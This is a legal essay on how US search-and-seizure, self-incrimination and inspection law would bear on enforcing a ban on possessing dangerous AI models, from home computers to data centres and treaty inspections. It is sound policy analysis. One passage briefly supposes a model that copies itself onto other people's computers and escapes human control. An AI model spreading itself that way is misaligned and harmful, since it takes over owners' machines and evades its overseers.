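The leading case on searches of digital devices is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riley v. California* (2014). Police stopped David Riley for driving with an expired registration, found loaded guns in his car, arrested him and looked through his phone. Officers usually need no warrant to search what an arrested person is carrying, but the Court unanimously refused to extend that rule to the contents of phones. It reasoned that a phone search would typically expose "far more than the most exhaustive search of a house" (quoted in Constitutional Law Reporter). That reasoning applies at least as strongly to a computer inside a house.

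*Riley* left some exceptions to the warrant requirement in place. Police could search the computer without a warrant if the hobbyist consented or in an emergency. But if they merely feared that she would delete the file, they could usually hold the computer while they applied for a warrant.

A computer's owner would lose much of her protection at an international airport. The Second Circuit held in September 2026 that border agents may search a traveller's phone without a warrant or any suspicion (Kalmbacher, 2026, *Border agents can search cellphones without a warrant or reasonable suspicion*). The same reasoning would probably cover a laptop. The Ninth Circuit is stricter. In *United States v. Cano* (2019), it allowed border agents to search phones only for digital contraband, and required some suspicion for a forensic examination. But if Congress made it a crime to possess a model, that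 model would be digital contraband, so agents could look for it even under the stricter rule.

### What would agents have to tell the judge?

To establish probable cause for a search of the hobbyist's computer, the agents' affidavit would need to

- identify the banned model and explain how an examiner would recognise it,
- give facts suggesting that she has it,
- connect it to this computer at this address, and
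- give some reason to think that it is still there.

Cases about child abuse images suggest how much evidence police need for a warrant. In *United States v. Gourde* (2006), the Ninth Circuit upheld a warrant against a man who had paid for more than two months of membership in a website that openly offered such images, although agents could not show that he had downloaded any. In *United States v. Falso* (2008), the Second Circuit found no probable cause because agents could say only that a man appeared to have visited, or tried to visit, a similar site. A record of the hobbyist downloading the model after the ban would be stronger than the evidence in either case, if agents could show that she was the person using the internet address in the record.

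A download from before the ban is harder to use as grounds for a warrant. The download was lawful, so agents would have to show that the hobbyist kept the file after the ban took effect. They could cite *United States v. Seiver* (2012), in which the Seventh Circuit accepted seven-month-old evidence because files last a long time on a disk and examiners can often recover deleted ones. But Seiver's old files were evidence of a crime even if he had deleted them, and the remains of a model deleted before the ban would not be. A judge might reasonably ask for some sign that she still had the model, such as a recent message asking how to make it run faster.

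Owning a powerful graphics card would almost certainly not be enough. Suppose that 20 million home computers have a suitable card, and that all 100,000 copies of the banned model are on those machines. The chance that any one of them holds the model is then

100,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.5%.

Courts have never set a numerical threshold for probable cause, but 1 in 200 is too low to count as a fair probability. An officer might add that, in his experience, people buy such cards to run banned models. The ACLU's *Digital Age Warrants Appendix* (2023), a collection of sample arguments for defence lawyers, argues that an officer's "training and experience" cannot establish probable cause without facts about the particular case.

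The greater risk is that police will combine several weak signs. In 2011 a Missouri state trooper saw Robert Harte leave a gardening shop that sold indoor growing equipment. Months later, sheriff's deputies in Kansas searched the family's rubbish and found wet tea leaves, which a chemical test wrongly identified as marijuana. They raided the house and found tomato plants. A federal appeals court let part of the family's lawsuit go ahead in 2017. A graphics card and a high electricity bill would be about as weak evidence of a banned model as Harte's visit to the shop was of growing marijuana.

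### One file among hundreds of thousands

A warrant must also describe what officers may look for. A banned model is easy to name, but its owner can rename the file or hide it anywhere on the disk, so an examiner may claim to need access to every file on it.

In the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing, Inc.* (2010), federal agents had a warrant for the drug test results of ten baseball players. They copied a directory with results for hundreds of players and other athletes, and the agent in charge read through it himself. The government said it could keep the extra results under the plain view doctrine, which lets officers seize evidence of another crime that they come across during a lawful search. The judges rejected this argument, pointing out that if agents must open every file in case it is disguised, everything they take comes into plain view. They warned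 that a warrant for electronic data could become "in effect, a general warrant". Five of the eleven judges wanted magistrates to make the government give up the plain view doctrine before allowing it to search a computer.

Other courts have been less strict. In *United States v. Williams* (2010), quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the Fourth Circuit saw no reason to treat a computer differently from a file cabinet full of documents. Marquette University Law School noted that the Seventh Circuit also declined to follow the Ninth that year.

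These differences matter because many possession cases would probably begin with a search for something else. In *United States v. Schlingloff* (2012), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of Illinois, agents had a warrant to look for evidence of passport fraud. As he routinely did, the examiner turned on a software feature that compared files with a list of known child abuse images. It flagged two videos on the laptop of a man who was not the target, and the examiner opened them briefly to check. The judge threw out the evidence because the examiner had deliberately set up a search for something the warrant did not mention.

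An examiner in a tax case who added banned models to his list would run the same risk. But one trial judge's decision does not bind others, and the judge said that using the list might not have been enough by itself. He relied on the Seventh Circuit's decision in *USA v. Matthew Mann* (2010), which excluded only the four files that the same feature had flagged. An examiner who found a 5 GB model while sorting files in the ordinary way would run a much lower risk.

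A model's size could protect its owner's privacy. The hobbyist's model takes about 5 GB, while a letter or medical record usually takes less than a thousandth of that. A judge could tell examiners to start with files above 500 MB and search smaller ones only if they had reason to think she had split the model into pieces. ACLU (2026) similarly argues, in general terms, that warrants should not let police search every file when forensic tools can search narrowly. But prosecutors might also have to prove that she knew what the file was. The best evidence would be her saved conversations with the model, which could be the most private things on the disk.

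### Extra care with books and drafts

Judges are supposed to be especially careful about warrants for expressive material. In December 1963, Texas officers searched John Stanford's home in San Antonio under a warrant for books, records and other written material about the state's Communist Party. They took some 2,000 items, including works by Karl Marx, Pope John XXIII and Hugo Black, a sitting Supreme Court justice, but found no party records. In *Stanford v. Texas* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously held the warrant invalid. It said a warrant must describe books with "the most scrupulous exactitude" when officers want them because of the ideas they contain.

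A warrant for a named model would probably satisfy that standard, but one for "all materials relating to artificial intelligence" would look much like the Texas warrant. If Congress had banned the model for its abilities rather than its ideas, the government could argue that *Stanford* does not apply to the weights. But the hobbyist's stories and her conversations with the model are expressive even if the weights are not.

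The Supreme Court has limited this extra protection. In 1971, police searched the offices of a student newspaper at Stanford University for photographs of demonstrators who had injured officers, though nobody at the paper was a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Court held that police could still use a warrant, provided that judges applied the usual requirements with "particular exactitude". So the First Amendment affects how precisely a warrant must be written, but the Court held in *New York v. P.J. Video* (1986) that police need no more evidence to get a warrant for expressive material than for other things.

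Congress thought *Zurcher* gave publishers too little protection and passed the Privacy Protection Act in 1980. The act restricts searches for material that someone plans to publish, but it excludes contraband. In 1990 the Secret Service seized computers and the draft of a book from Steve Jackson Games, a publisher in Texas. A judge later awarded the company about $50,000 under the act. The act might protect stories that the hobbyist meant to publish, though it would not protect the banned model. Even then, she would have trouble winning damages, because the Sixth Circuit held in *Guest v. Leis* (2001) that police are not liable under the act for taking protected material mixed with evidence on a suspect's computer.

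### Is a scan for banned models a search?

Warrants are too slow for checking millions of computers. A government might instead require every computer to run a scanner that reports only banned models. If running the scanner is not a search, the Fourth Amendment would not require a warrant, or even a reason to suspect anyone.

The best support for this idea comes from drug cases. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express workers opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents, who tested a trace of it. The Supreme Court held that the test was not a search, because it could show only whether the powder was cocaine and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing cocaine. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), a state trooper stopped a driver for speeding, and a second trooper walked a drug dog around the car while the first wrote a warning. The dog smelled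 marijuana in the boot. The Court held that a dog sniff during a lawful stop does not violate the Fourth Amendment if it reveals only contraband.

A scanner that reports only whether files match a list seems similar to a drug-sniffing dog, but two other cases make the comparison doubtful because both concerned people's homes.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents in a parked car pointed a heat sensor at Danny Kyllo's house and detected the lamps he was using to grow marijuana. The Court held that this was a search, reasoning that the sensor might also have shown when someone was taking a bath and that all details inside a home are intimate. In *Caballes*, the Court distinguished the sensor from a drug dog because the sensor could detect lawful activity. Using a scanner that detected only banned models might therefore not be a search under *Kyllo*.

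*Florida v. Jardines* (2013) is a bigger obstacle. Police took a drug dog to the front porch of a house in Miami, where it smelled marijuana. The Court ruled five to four that this was a search, because visitors have implied permission to walk up and knock but not to bring a dog to look for evidence. It did not matter that the dog could detect only drugs. A compulsory scanner would intrude further, because it would run inside the house, on the hobbyist's processor, and read every file she had. The majority in *Jones* said that electronic signals without a physical trespass fall under the *Katz* test, so a court might not regard software as a physical intrusion. However, installing a program on her disk seems closer to attaching a tracker to a car than to listening for a signal from the street.

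### What courts have said about file fingerprints

The closest ruling on a scan by the government itself is *United States v. Crist* (2008), from a trial court in Pennsylvania. After Crist fell behind on his rent, a man clearing out the house gave Crist's computer to a friend, who found child abuse images and called the police. An agent copied the drive without a warrant, calculated a fingerprint for every file and compared the fingerprints with those of known images. The judge held that this was a search and excluded the evidence.

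In The Volokh Conspiracy's *District Court Holds that Running Hash Values on Computer Is A Search*, Orin Kerr called the result generally correct but noted that the government had not made its strongest argument, the comparison with the drug-sniffing dog in *Caballes*. He also thought it unclear whether the search happened when the agent copied the drive, fingerprinted the files or compared the fingerprints. Courts might be more willing to accept the agent's method if the scanner discarded every fingerprint that did not match. In the baseball case, however, the five judges who wanted stricter rules said that police should not use fingerprint tools unless a warrant specifically permits them and there is probable cause to expect the illegal files.

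Most other rulings concern a later step. Google compares users' uploads with fingerprints of known abuse images and reports matches, and the reports eventually reach the police. Courts in these cases consider whether an officer needs a warrant to open a file that Google's software has flagged but no employee has looked at.

Three federal appeals courts have held that police conduct a search when they open a flagged file that no one at the company has opened. The newest ruling is the Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Nico Aaron Lowers* (2026). Google had flagged 156 files and its staff had opened 31, but a detective opened three that the staff had not. The court accepted that dog sniffs and chemical tests are not searches because they give only a yes-or-no answer. It held that opening a file can reveal much more, because the software might have matched a merely similar picture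 or a reviewer might have mislabelled the original. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree, at least for exact matches. Lawfare quotes the Fifth Circuit's view that digital fingerprints identify such images "with almost absolute certainty".

The courts' disagreement is limited to exact matches. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson* (2026), decided in July, Google's software could flag slightly altered copies of known videos. The judges knew of no court that had let police rely on an approximate match to open a file without a warrant, and they declined to decide whether police could. A scanner would need approximate matching to find models, since people compress and fine-tune them.

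Under the reasoning in *Lowers*, a scan might not be a search, but an officer would need a warrant to look at what it found. The scanner's report could help justify that warrant. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that an alert from a well-trained dog can provide probable cause. But a flag from a scanner that was right about one flag in six, as in the earlier example, would hardly show the fair probability that probable cause requires.

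Winning this argument might not help a defendant much. Courts often exclude evidence from an illegal search, but only when exclusion would discourage police from breaking the rules again. Lowers stayed in prison because officers found the evidence behind his charges months later, after he let them search his phone and laptop. Johnson's conviction stood because the detective had relied on a magistrate's advice, whether or not it was correct, that he did not need a warrant.

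### Lawful copies and false alarms

The comparison with a drug dog works only if a positive result always means that someone has broken the law. Under many plausible bans, some possession would be lawful. Safety researchers would need permission to hold dangerous models, and Britain has proposed an exemption for testers. A ban might also exempt copies that people downloaded before it took effect. In either case, the scanner would reveal lawful possession, which people have a right to keep private.

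In *People v. McKnight* (2019), Colorado's supreme court likewise held that using a drug-detection dog on a truck was a search under the state constitution. The state had let adults possess small amounts of marijuana, and the dog's alert did not show whether it had smelled marijuana or an illegal drug, so the sniff could detect something lawful. A right to keep models at home would have a similar effect nationwide. If *Stanley v. Georgia* protects the hobbyist's copy, the model is not contraband while it stays in her house, even if selling it is a crime.

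False alarms weaken the argument too, because whenever a scanner flags a lawful model by mistake, the government learns what lawful software someone uses. Justice Souter made a similar point in his *Caballes* dissent, calling the infallible dog a legal fiction and citing tests in which dogs gave false alerts between 12.5% and 60% of the time. The majority was not persuaded, so errors alone may not defeat the argument. But a false alert delays a driver for perhaps half an hour, whereas the hobbyist could lose her computer for months while an examiner reads its contents.

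A court would therefore probably treat a compulsory scan of home computers as a search, mainly because of *Jardines* but also because of the likely exemptions. The consequences of ruling otherwise would also trouble many judges. Justice Ginsburg warned in *Caballes* that police could now take dogs through any car park without suspecting anyone, and a scanner could check every home computer in the country at once, also without suspicion. If the scan is a search, the government would have to argue that it is reasonable even without suspicion, as some regulatory inspections are.

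### Searching from a distance

Police can also search a computer by breaking into it over the internet. The best-known example involved Playpen, a hidden website for child abuse images. People reached it through Tor, a network that conceals its users' internet addresses. The FBI seized the site in February 2015 and ran it from Virginia for about two weeks. A magistrate judge there approved a single warrant to send software to the computer of anyone who logged in. The software made each computer send back its real internet address and a few other identifying details. It reached more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries, and agents then sought separate warrants to search the homes of suspects in the United States.

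At the time, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally let magistrates approve searches only in their own districts. Many trial judges concluded that the Playpen warrant broke the rule. But all 11 federal appeals courts that considered the warrant let prosecutors use the evidence, mainly because the agents had relied on the warrant in good faith.

The Supreme Court had already approved a change to the rule, which took effect in December 2016. A magistrate may now authorise a remote search outside the district if someone has used technology to hide where the computer is, or if hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts. The change affects which judge may issue the warrant, but the warrant still needs probable cause and a particular description.

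The FBI could try the Playpen method on a site that distributed a banned model. The method would work best against a hidden site that offered nothing else, because anyone who logged in would probably want the model. A general site such as Hugging Face offers huge numbers of lawful models, so a visit to it doesn't show that the visitor wanted the banned one. The method would not find the hobbyist, because she already has her copy and runs it offline.

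The second part of the rule could matter more for models that escape human control. In April 2021 a federal court in Texas let the FBI remove malicious software from hundreds of privately owned servers that hackers had broken into, and the FBI told the owners afterwards. A model that spread itself to other people's computers without permission would closely resemble that software, so agents could probably get a warrant to find the copies and might be allowed to delete them. The rule would not cover a copy that the computer's owner downloaded on purpose.

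### Can police make her unlock it?

Suppose agents take the hobbyist's computer with a valid warrant and find that she has encrypted the disk. They may try to break the encryption. If they fail, they may ask a court to order her to enter the password. She could then invoke the Fifth Amendment, which says that nobody may be forced to be a witness against herself in a criminal case.

That right covers communication but not physical evidence, so police can make a suspect give blood or stand in a line-up. The Congressional Research Service's *Catch Me If You Scan* (2020) explains the traditional comparison between handing over the key to a strongbox, which is a physical object, and revealing the combination of a safe, which is in the suspect's mind. Most courts agree that entering a password communicates something, because it shows at least that the person knows it.

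Courts disagree about an exception for things that the government already knows. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court let the government demand tax papers because it already knew that the papers existed and who had them, so handing them over told it almost nothing new. Some courts apply this exception if police can show the suspect knows the password. Others also require police to know what is on the device. Indiana's highest court took the stricter view in 2020, reasoning that someone who unlocks a phone reveals that she knows the password, that the files exist and that she possessed them (Indiana Courts, 2020).

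Massachusetts requires the state to prove only that the suspect knows the password, but it must do so beyond a reasonable doubt, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Indiana joins national split over Fifth Amendment technology question*. Illinois's highest court also let the state compel a suspect to enter a passcode. Abid's *police should not be allowed compel our cell phone passwords* criticises that decision as a modern form of forced testimony. In *State v. Valdez* (2023), the Utah Supreme Court held that the foregone-conclusion exception does not apply when police ask a suspect to say his passcode aloud.

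The table applies these rules to the hobbyist, assuming that police can prove the computer is hers and that she once downloaded the model.

| Where | What the government must already know | Could a court make her unlock it? |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, Illinois | That she knows the password | Probably |
| Massachusetts | The same, beyond reasonable doubt | Probably, if she is the only user |
| Indiana, Eleventh Circuit | That she knows the password and that particular files are there | Only with evidence that she kept the model |
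| Pennsylvania | No exception for passwords | No |
| Utah | No exception for a spoken passcode | Not by making her say it |

The stricter rules protect her most when police cannot prove that the model is still on her disk, which is also when a possession ban would be hardest to enforce. A court in Indiana would probably not make her provide the missing proof by giving up her password. Police who already had that proof would hardly need the password.

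A fingerprint lock may give a suspect less legal protection than a password. In *United States v. Payne* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that police could make a man unlock his phone with his thumb, because this took no more thought than giving blood. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Brown* (2025). As the Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment?* explains, the court reasoned that by unlocking the phone, the suspect had shown that he controlled it and knew how to open it. The Supreme Court has not settled this dispute.

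Someone who disobeys a valid order to unlock a device can go to jail for contempt of court. Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police officer, spent more than four years in jail after he said he could not remember the passwords to his hard drives. In 2020 the Third Circuit ordered his release, holding that federal law limits such confinement to 18 months. If possessing a banned model carried a sentence of several years, an owner with an encrypted disk might accept 18 months in jail rather than unlock it.

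## Could officials inspect without suspicion of a crime?

Officials can inspect many businesses without suspecting anyone of a crime, but they almost certainly could not inspect home computers that way. To enforce regulations, they can often get a warrant by showing that they chose a site fairly, and in a few trades they need no warrant at all. A licensing law for AI could probably bring chip factories and data centres under one of these rules. The reasoning behind the rules does not apply to a file on a home computer, and a treaty would not change that. No court has yet applied any of this law to AI.

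### From a flat in San Francisco to a junkyard in Brooklyn

In November 1963, a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit to an apartment building heard that a tenant named Camara was living on the ground floor, which the building's permit apparently did not allow. Inspectors tried three times to enter, but Camara refused because they had no warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that he had a right to insist on a warrant.

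But the Court also made the warrant much easier to get, because inspectors do not have to suspect a violation in a particular home. A judge can approve inspections across a whole area if the city has reasonable standards for choosing it, such as the age of the buildings or the time since the last inspection. The Court thought these inspections were reasonable because people had long accepted them, faulty wiring can't be seen from the street, and inspectors were not looking for anything personal or for evidence of crime.

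On the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), a case about a locked warehouse, the Court required a warrant for business premises too. Bill Barlow relied on these rulings in 1975, when he turned away a federal safety inspector who asked to look around his plumbing and electrical firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Court agreed that the inspector needed a warrant, but said he could get one by showing that he had picked the firm under a neutral plan. The government argued that owners would hide their violations while inspectors went to court. The justices replied that most owners consent, and that a judge can issue a warrant without telling the owner.

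Sanders's bill on AI data centres, like the safety law in Barlow's case, does not mention warrants. If the bill passed, a court would probably require a warrant, or some equivalent, whenever an owner objected to an inspection.

Some businesses get less protection. In 1982 five plainclothes police officers walked into Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of the cars he had bought. He had neither. They checked the identification numbers on some of his cars and parts, found that several were stolen, and arrested him. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the inspection, although the officers had no warrant and no particular reason to suspect him. It held that the owner of a "closely regulated" business has less privacy to lose, and that officials may inspect without a warrant if

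1. the government has a substantial interest in regulating the business,
2. inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work, and
3. the law does the job of a warrant, by telling owners to expect inspections and by limiting their time, place and scope.

The Court has since kept this exception small. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down the rule by five votes to four. It said that in 45 years it had found only four closely regulated industries: liquor, guns, mining and car junkyards. It did not add hotels because they are not "intrinsically dangerous". Owners of other businesses who object to an inspection must be able to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they face a penalty.

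The burden on the government is light because an officer can write out an administrative subpoena (an agency's own demand for records) without any evidence of wrongdoing. The officer can also guard the records if the owner seems likely to tamper with them before the hearing. *Patel* cites a count of about 335 federal powers to issue such subpoenas that existed in 2002.

### Four sites

Suppose Congress licensed chip factories, required anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents to register, and allowed inspections to enforce both rules. Suppose it also made it a crime to possess certain models.

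| Site | Warrant under a neutral plan | Inspection with no warrant | Demand for records, with a chance to object first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Registered data centre | Yes | Perhaps, for the building and equipment | Yes, for the operator's own records |
| Start-up with 20 H100s in an office | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Home with one gaming card | Almost certainly not, for the computer's contents | No | Nothing to demand, because the owner keeps no required records |

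The Supreme Court accepted warrantless inspections of junkyards, which are not especially dangerous, because they were the main market for stolen cars. A government lawyer could make a similar argument about chip factories, which are not dangerous in the way mines are, because a few of them supply almost everyone who might train a dangerous model. The argument is weakest on the need for surprise. Stolen cars pass through a junkyard quickly, but an advanced chip takes months to make, and nobody can hide a production line in the day or so it takes to get a warrant. Inspectors could easily get into the factory with a warrant, so a judge might see little reason to let them in without one.

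Surprise matters much more at a data centre, where an operator can stop a forbidden training run in seconds. The industry's newness weakens the government's case but doesn't defeat it. *Burger* quotes an earlier warning that if only old industries qualified for warrantless inspection, a new one such as nuclear power never could, however dangerous it was. In 2024 a federal appeals court considered which industries qualify in a case about inspections under a Kansas law on pet businesses. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the factors it identified include the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the rules are and whether other places have similar ones. All of these would count against warrantless inspection of AI data centres today, and a detailed licensing law could change only some of them.

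Inspecting the machines at a data centre is easier to justify than searching the data on them. A mine owner who accepts inspections gives up some of his own privacy, but a data centre also holds the files and conversations of customers who never applied for a licence. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, sees significant constitutional concerns when oversight of computing power requires access to users' encrypted data. Constant monitoring would also go further than the visits in *Burger*. The Liberty Justice Center's brief in *Thompson v Wilson*, which concerns continuous GPS tracking of lobster boats, calls such tracking more invasive than the writs of assistance that gave British customs officers broad powers to search. Inspectors could probably count the chips and check power records without suspicion of a crime, but a rule that also let them read customers' chats without suspicion would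 be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

The start-up's 20 H100s would put it over the registration limit. Officials could get a warrant by drawing names at random from a list of everyone who had bought more than 16. Staying off the register would not help the start-up much, since Burger had no licence either. But it would be hard to call the firm part of a closely regulated industry. It might be designing medicines or animating films, with only its hardware in common with a frontier lab. The *Patel* majority worried that the exception for closely regulated industries would become the rule if ordinary licences and health standards were enough to trigger it. Applying the exception to every office with a few AI servers would raise the same worry. Officials would therefore probably need to get a warrant or give the start-up a hearing before inspecting. Even then, inspectors checking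 for unregistered training would have little reason to open the staff's laptops.

The hobbyist's single card at home is far below the registration limit, so the chip rules would not apply to her and inspectors could only be looking for a banned model. The government's best argument would be that a dangerous model is like faulty wiring, which outsiders cannot see and the owner may not know about. But the public has not traditionally accepted inspections of private computers, which are among the most personal kinds of search.

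The comparison with wiring also fails because possessing the model would be a crime. In *Camara*, the justices considered almost this situation. They said that the police's interest in recovering stolen goods or contraband "would hardly justify a sweeping search of an entire city". Even with a warrant, officers need probable cause to expect the goods in a particular dwelling. The government would therefore need an ordinary criminal warrant to search the hobbyist's disk. The weakest part of its case for inspecting without one would be the claim that a search for contraband is a safety inspection.

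Her legal position would be weaker if she charged strangers to use the model on her home computer, because she would be running a business from home. The Kansas law required owners to make their premises available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in its *Amicus Brief in Johnson v Smith* (2023) that a business owner's privacy interest is greatest when the business is in the home. The Tenth Circuit (2024) sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the business was closely regulated and, if so, whether warrantless inspections were reasonable.

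### What do the usual precedents allow in a house?

People who want AI inspections often point to existing controls on dangerous things, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit chemical plants around the world. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two leaders of MIRI, cites the organisation that runs those inspections as a model for the agency it would create.

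Under the American statute that carries out the convention, found in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the government must first ask the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant. To get one, it must show a judge that the plant is required to report data and that the international inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure. For some plants, that procedure is random selection, weighted by geography and by what the inspectors know about each site.

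The statute also limits how often routine inspections happen. Most types of plant can be inspected only once a year, and the lower-risk types share a national limit of 20 inspections a year. If an AI law applied the limit of 20 to 1,000 data centres, each would be inspected about once every 50 years. Inspectors may not see research data unless the convention requires it. That rule would be awkward for AI, because inspectors would want to see training code and experimental results.

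The rule is stricter for a challenge inspection, which is made because another country suspects a violation. If the owner refuses, the government needs an ordinary criminal search warrant. That warrant can cover computers, and the rule does not exclude houses, but it gives officials no more power over a home than the police already have. Routine inspections would not reach an ordinary home, because its owner has no chemical production to report.

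Nuclear licensing is more intrusive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at power plants, and its rules require the plants to give them free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. This is the closest American parallel to the SAFE AI Act's plan to put government evaluators inside AI companies. However, millions of people have smoke detectors that contain a tiny amount of radioactive americium, and the rules exempt them from needing a licence, so no inspector comes to check. Under a 2006 federal law, visits by international nuclear inspectors again require consent or a warrant.

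The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can get an administrative warrant to inspect a manufacturer or pharmacy registered to handle controlled drugs. It must show a valid public interest in enforcing the drug laws, but it does not need evidence that the business has done anything wrong. The Food and Drug Administration inspects drug factories under a separate law that does not mention warrants, and in 1981 a federal appeals court treated drug manufacturing as closely regulated. Patients do not have to register with the DEA, so it cannot use these warrants to inspect the drugs they keep at home. However, a registered doctor who kept her stock of controlled drugs at home could face an inspection there.

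The reasoning in *Barlow's* suggests that Congress could not authorize inspections of homes without suspicion by making all owners of graphics cards register. Someone who opens a gun shop chooses a trade in which inspections are well known, and so in effect agrees to them. The justices called it a fiction to say that a plumber had consented just by running a business that affected interstate commerce. The argument for consent is even weaker for a person who buys a graphics card to play games.

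### A bird treaty and a murder trial

A treaty could not authorize home searches that the Constitution forbids, but it can sometimes widen what Congress may regulate. In 1913 Congress limited the hunting of migratory birds, and two federal trial courts held that it had no power to do so. The United States then signed a treaty with Britain to protect birds that flew between the United States and Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. The Supreme Court upheld that law in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), but the case was about the powers of the states, not anyone's rights against a search. Congress may not need a treaty to ban AI models, because it can probably do so under its power over interstate commerce.

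If the United States signed a treaty promising inspectors access to private homes, American courts would still require whatever warrant the Fourth Amendment demands. The principle comes from *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Clarice Covert killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, at a base in England, and the military tried her without a jury under an agreement with Britain. The Supreme Court held that the military could not try her this way. Justice Black wrote that no agreement with another country can free the government from the limits in the Constitution. Only three other justices joined his opinion, but a majority endorsed the principle in *Boos v. Barry* (1988).

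Judges may also narrowly interpret laws that carry out treaties. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. Federal prosecutors charged her under the law that carries out the chemical weapons treaty. The Supreme Court held in *Bond v. United States* (2014) that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover a local assault. Three justices would have gone further and limited the treaty power itself. Courts might likewise decide that a law written to stop secret superintelligence projects does not cover someone with one small model.

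A treaty would be more useful for routine inspections of businesses. If an international agency chose data centres at random from a declared list, its choices would be good evidence of the neutral plan that *Barlow's* requires.

Surprise visits by foreign inspectors would be more difficult. The draft treaty would require a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours, with at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country. An American judge can issue a warrant in 24 hours if the evidence is ready, but the evidence may come from a foreign intelligence service that does not want to explain how it got it. If Congress applied the rule it uses for chemical weapons, the government would have to show the judge probable cause to believe that someone had broken the law, and a vague tip from China would not be enough. Without a warrant, the owner could keep the inspectors out, and the United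 States would be in breach of the treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting a country take its constitutional rules on searches into account when it gives access. The draft treaty's article on challenge inspections has no such exception. It would also let officials inspect people and vehicles leaving the site during the 24 hours. American police can often hold a place while they wait for a warrant, but they generally need a reason to suspect a particular person before searching them.

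Some lawyers doubt that American law allows foreign officials to carry out searches. John Yoo argued in 1998 that the chemical weapons inspections gave federal power to people whom no American official had appointed. The statute partly addresses this objection, because an American judge issues the warrant and federal employees accompany the inspectors. It also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. China would be unlikely to accept that exception in an AI treaty unless it got the same one, and both countries could then keep inspectors out of the military sites where a secret project would be easiest to hide.

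### Is the danger itself enough?

The remaining argument is that a catastrophe would be so bad that officials should be able to search without suspecting anyone in particular. Courts allow some such searches for "special needs" beyond ordinary law enforcement. Railways may test workers for drugs after serious accidents, and schools may test student athletes. The most helpful precedent for supporters of AI searches may be *MacWade v. Kelly* (2006). After the July 2005 London bombings, New York police began searching randomly chosen bags at subway entrances, and a federal appeals court upheld the programme. But riders could avoid the search by leaving the station, while the hobbyist could not so easily avoid a scan of her home.

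The Supreme Court rejected a broader version of the argument in *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000). Between August and November 1998, police in Indianapolis stopped 1,161 cars at six roadblocks and walked a drug dog around each one. They arrested 104 people, about half of them for drug crimes. The Court accepted that drugs cause terrible harm but said that "the gravity of the threat alone" could not determine what methods the police may use. It held that the roadblocks were unconstitutional because their main purpose was to find evidence of ordinary crime.

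The Court objected to the purpose of the roadblocks rather than their success rate. They led to arrests in about 9% of stops, whereas the Court had earlier upheld an immigration checkpoint where agents found illegal immigrants in 0.12% of the cars. It had also upheld roadblocks to catch drunk drivers, who are an immediate danger to others on the road. The government could therefore not justify a scan of home computers just by making it more accurate. It would have to show that the scan had a purpose other than catching people who broke the law.

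Inspections without suspicion would be difficult to justify if possession carried a prison sentence. The government could say it wanted to prevent a disaster, not punish anyone, but almost every criminal law protects public safety in some way, as the Court pointed out in *Edmond*. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to the police. The hospital said it wanted to get the women into treatment. The Court looked at the immediate purpose, which was to produce evidence, and held that testing the women without their consent was unconstitutional.

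Criminal penalties do not always invalidate an inspection. San Francisco could prosecute people for breaking its housing code, and Burger's inspection led to criminal charges. Courts look at the main purpose of the whole programme. In May 2025, the legal blog Inside Privacy reported that a federal court in Texas had refused an administrative warrant for immigration enforcement at a workplace, and noted that such warrants usually concern public health or safety. An AI agency would have a better case if its inspectors checked the security of registered computers than if they looked for people to arrest.

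A government that mainly wanted to get rid of the model could have the scanning software delete banned files and report nobody. That would separate the scan from ordinary policing and make it a little more like a compulsory vaccination. But the software would still read everything on a private computer, and the government would give up the threat of prison that was supposed to make people delete their copies themselves.

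An emergency might justify some inspections without suspicion. The Court said in *Edmond* that police could almost certainly set up a roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack, and *Camara* left room for quarantines and the seizure of bad food. If a dangerous model were copying itself from one home computer to another, a judge might well allow a short, narrow scan to find it. A permanent programme would be much harder to defend as an emergency measure. Scher and colleagues want to hold back superintelligence until it is safe to build, which they say could take decades, and no court has treated an emergency as lasting that long.

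## Can the government get the information from companies instead?

The government can often get the information from companies. Companies keep records of who bought a chip, rented a server or downloaded a file, and officials can usually get those records without a warrant. Officials generally need a warrant for stored content, such as customers' files and messages. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment protects phone location records even when Google holds them, but the Court did not decide whether the amendment also protects a list of people who downloaded something. If Congress ordered companies to search their customers' computers, courts would probably treat the companies as agents of the government.

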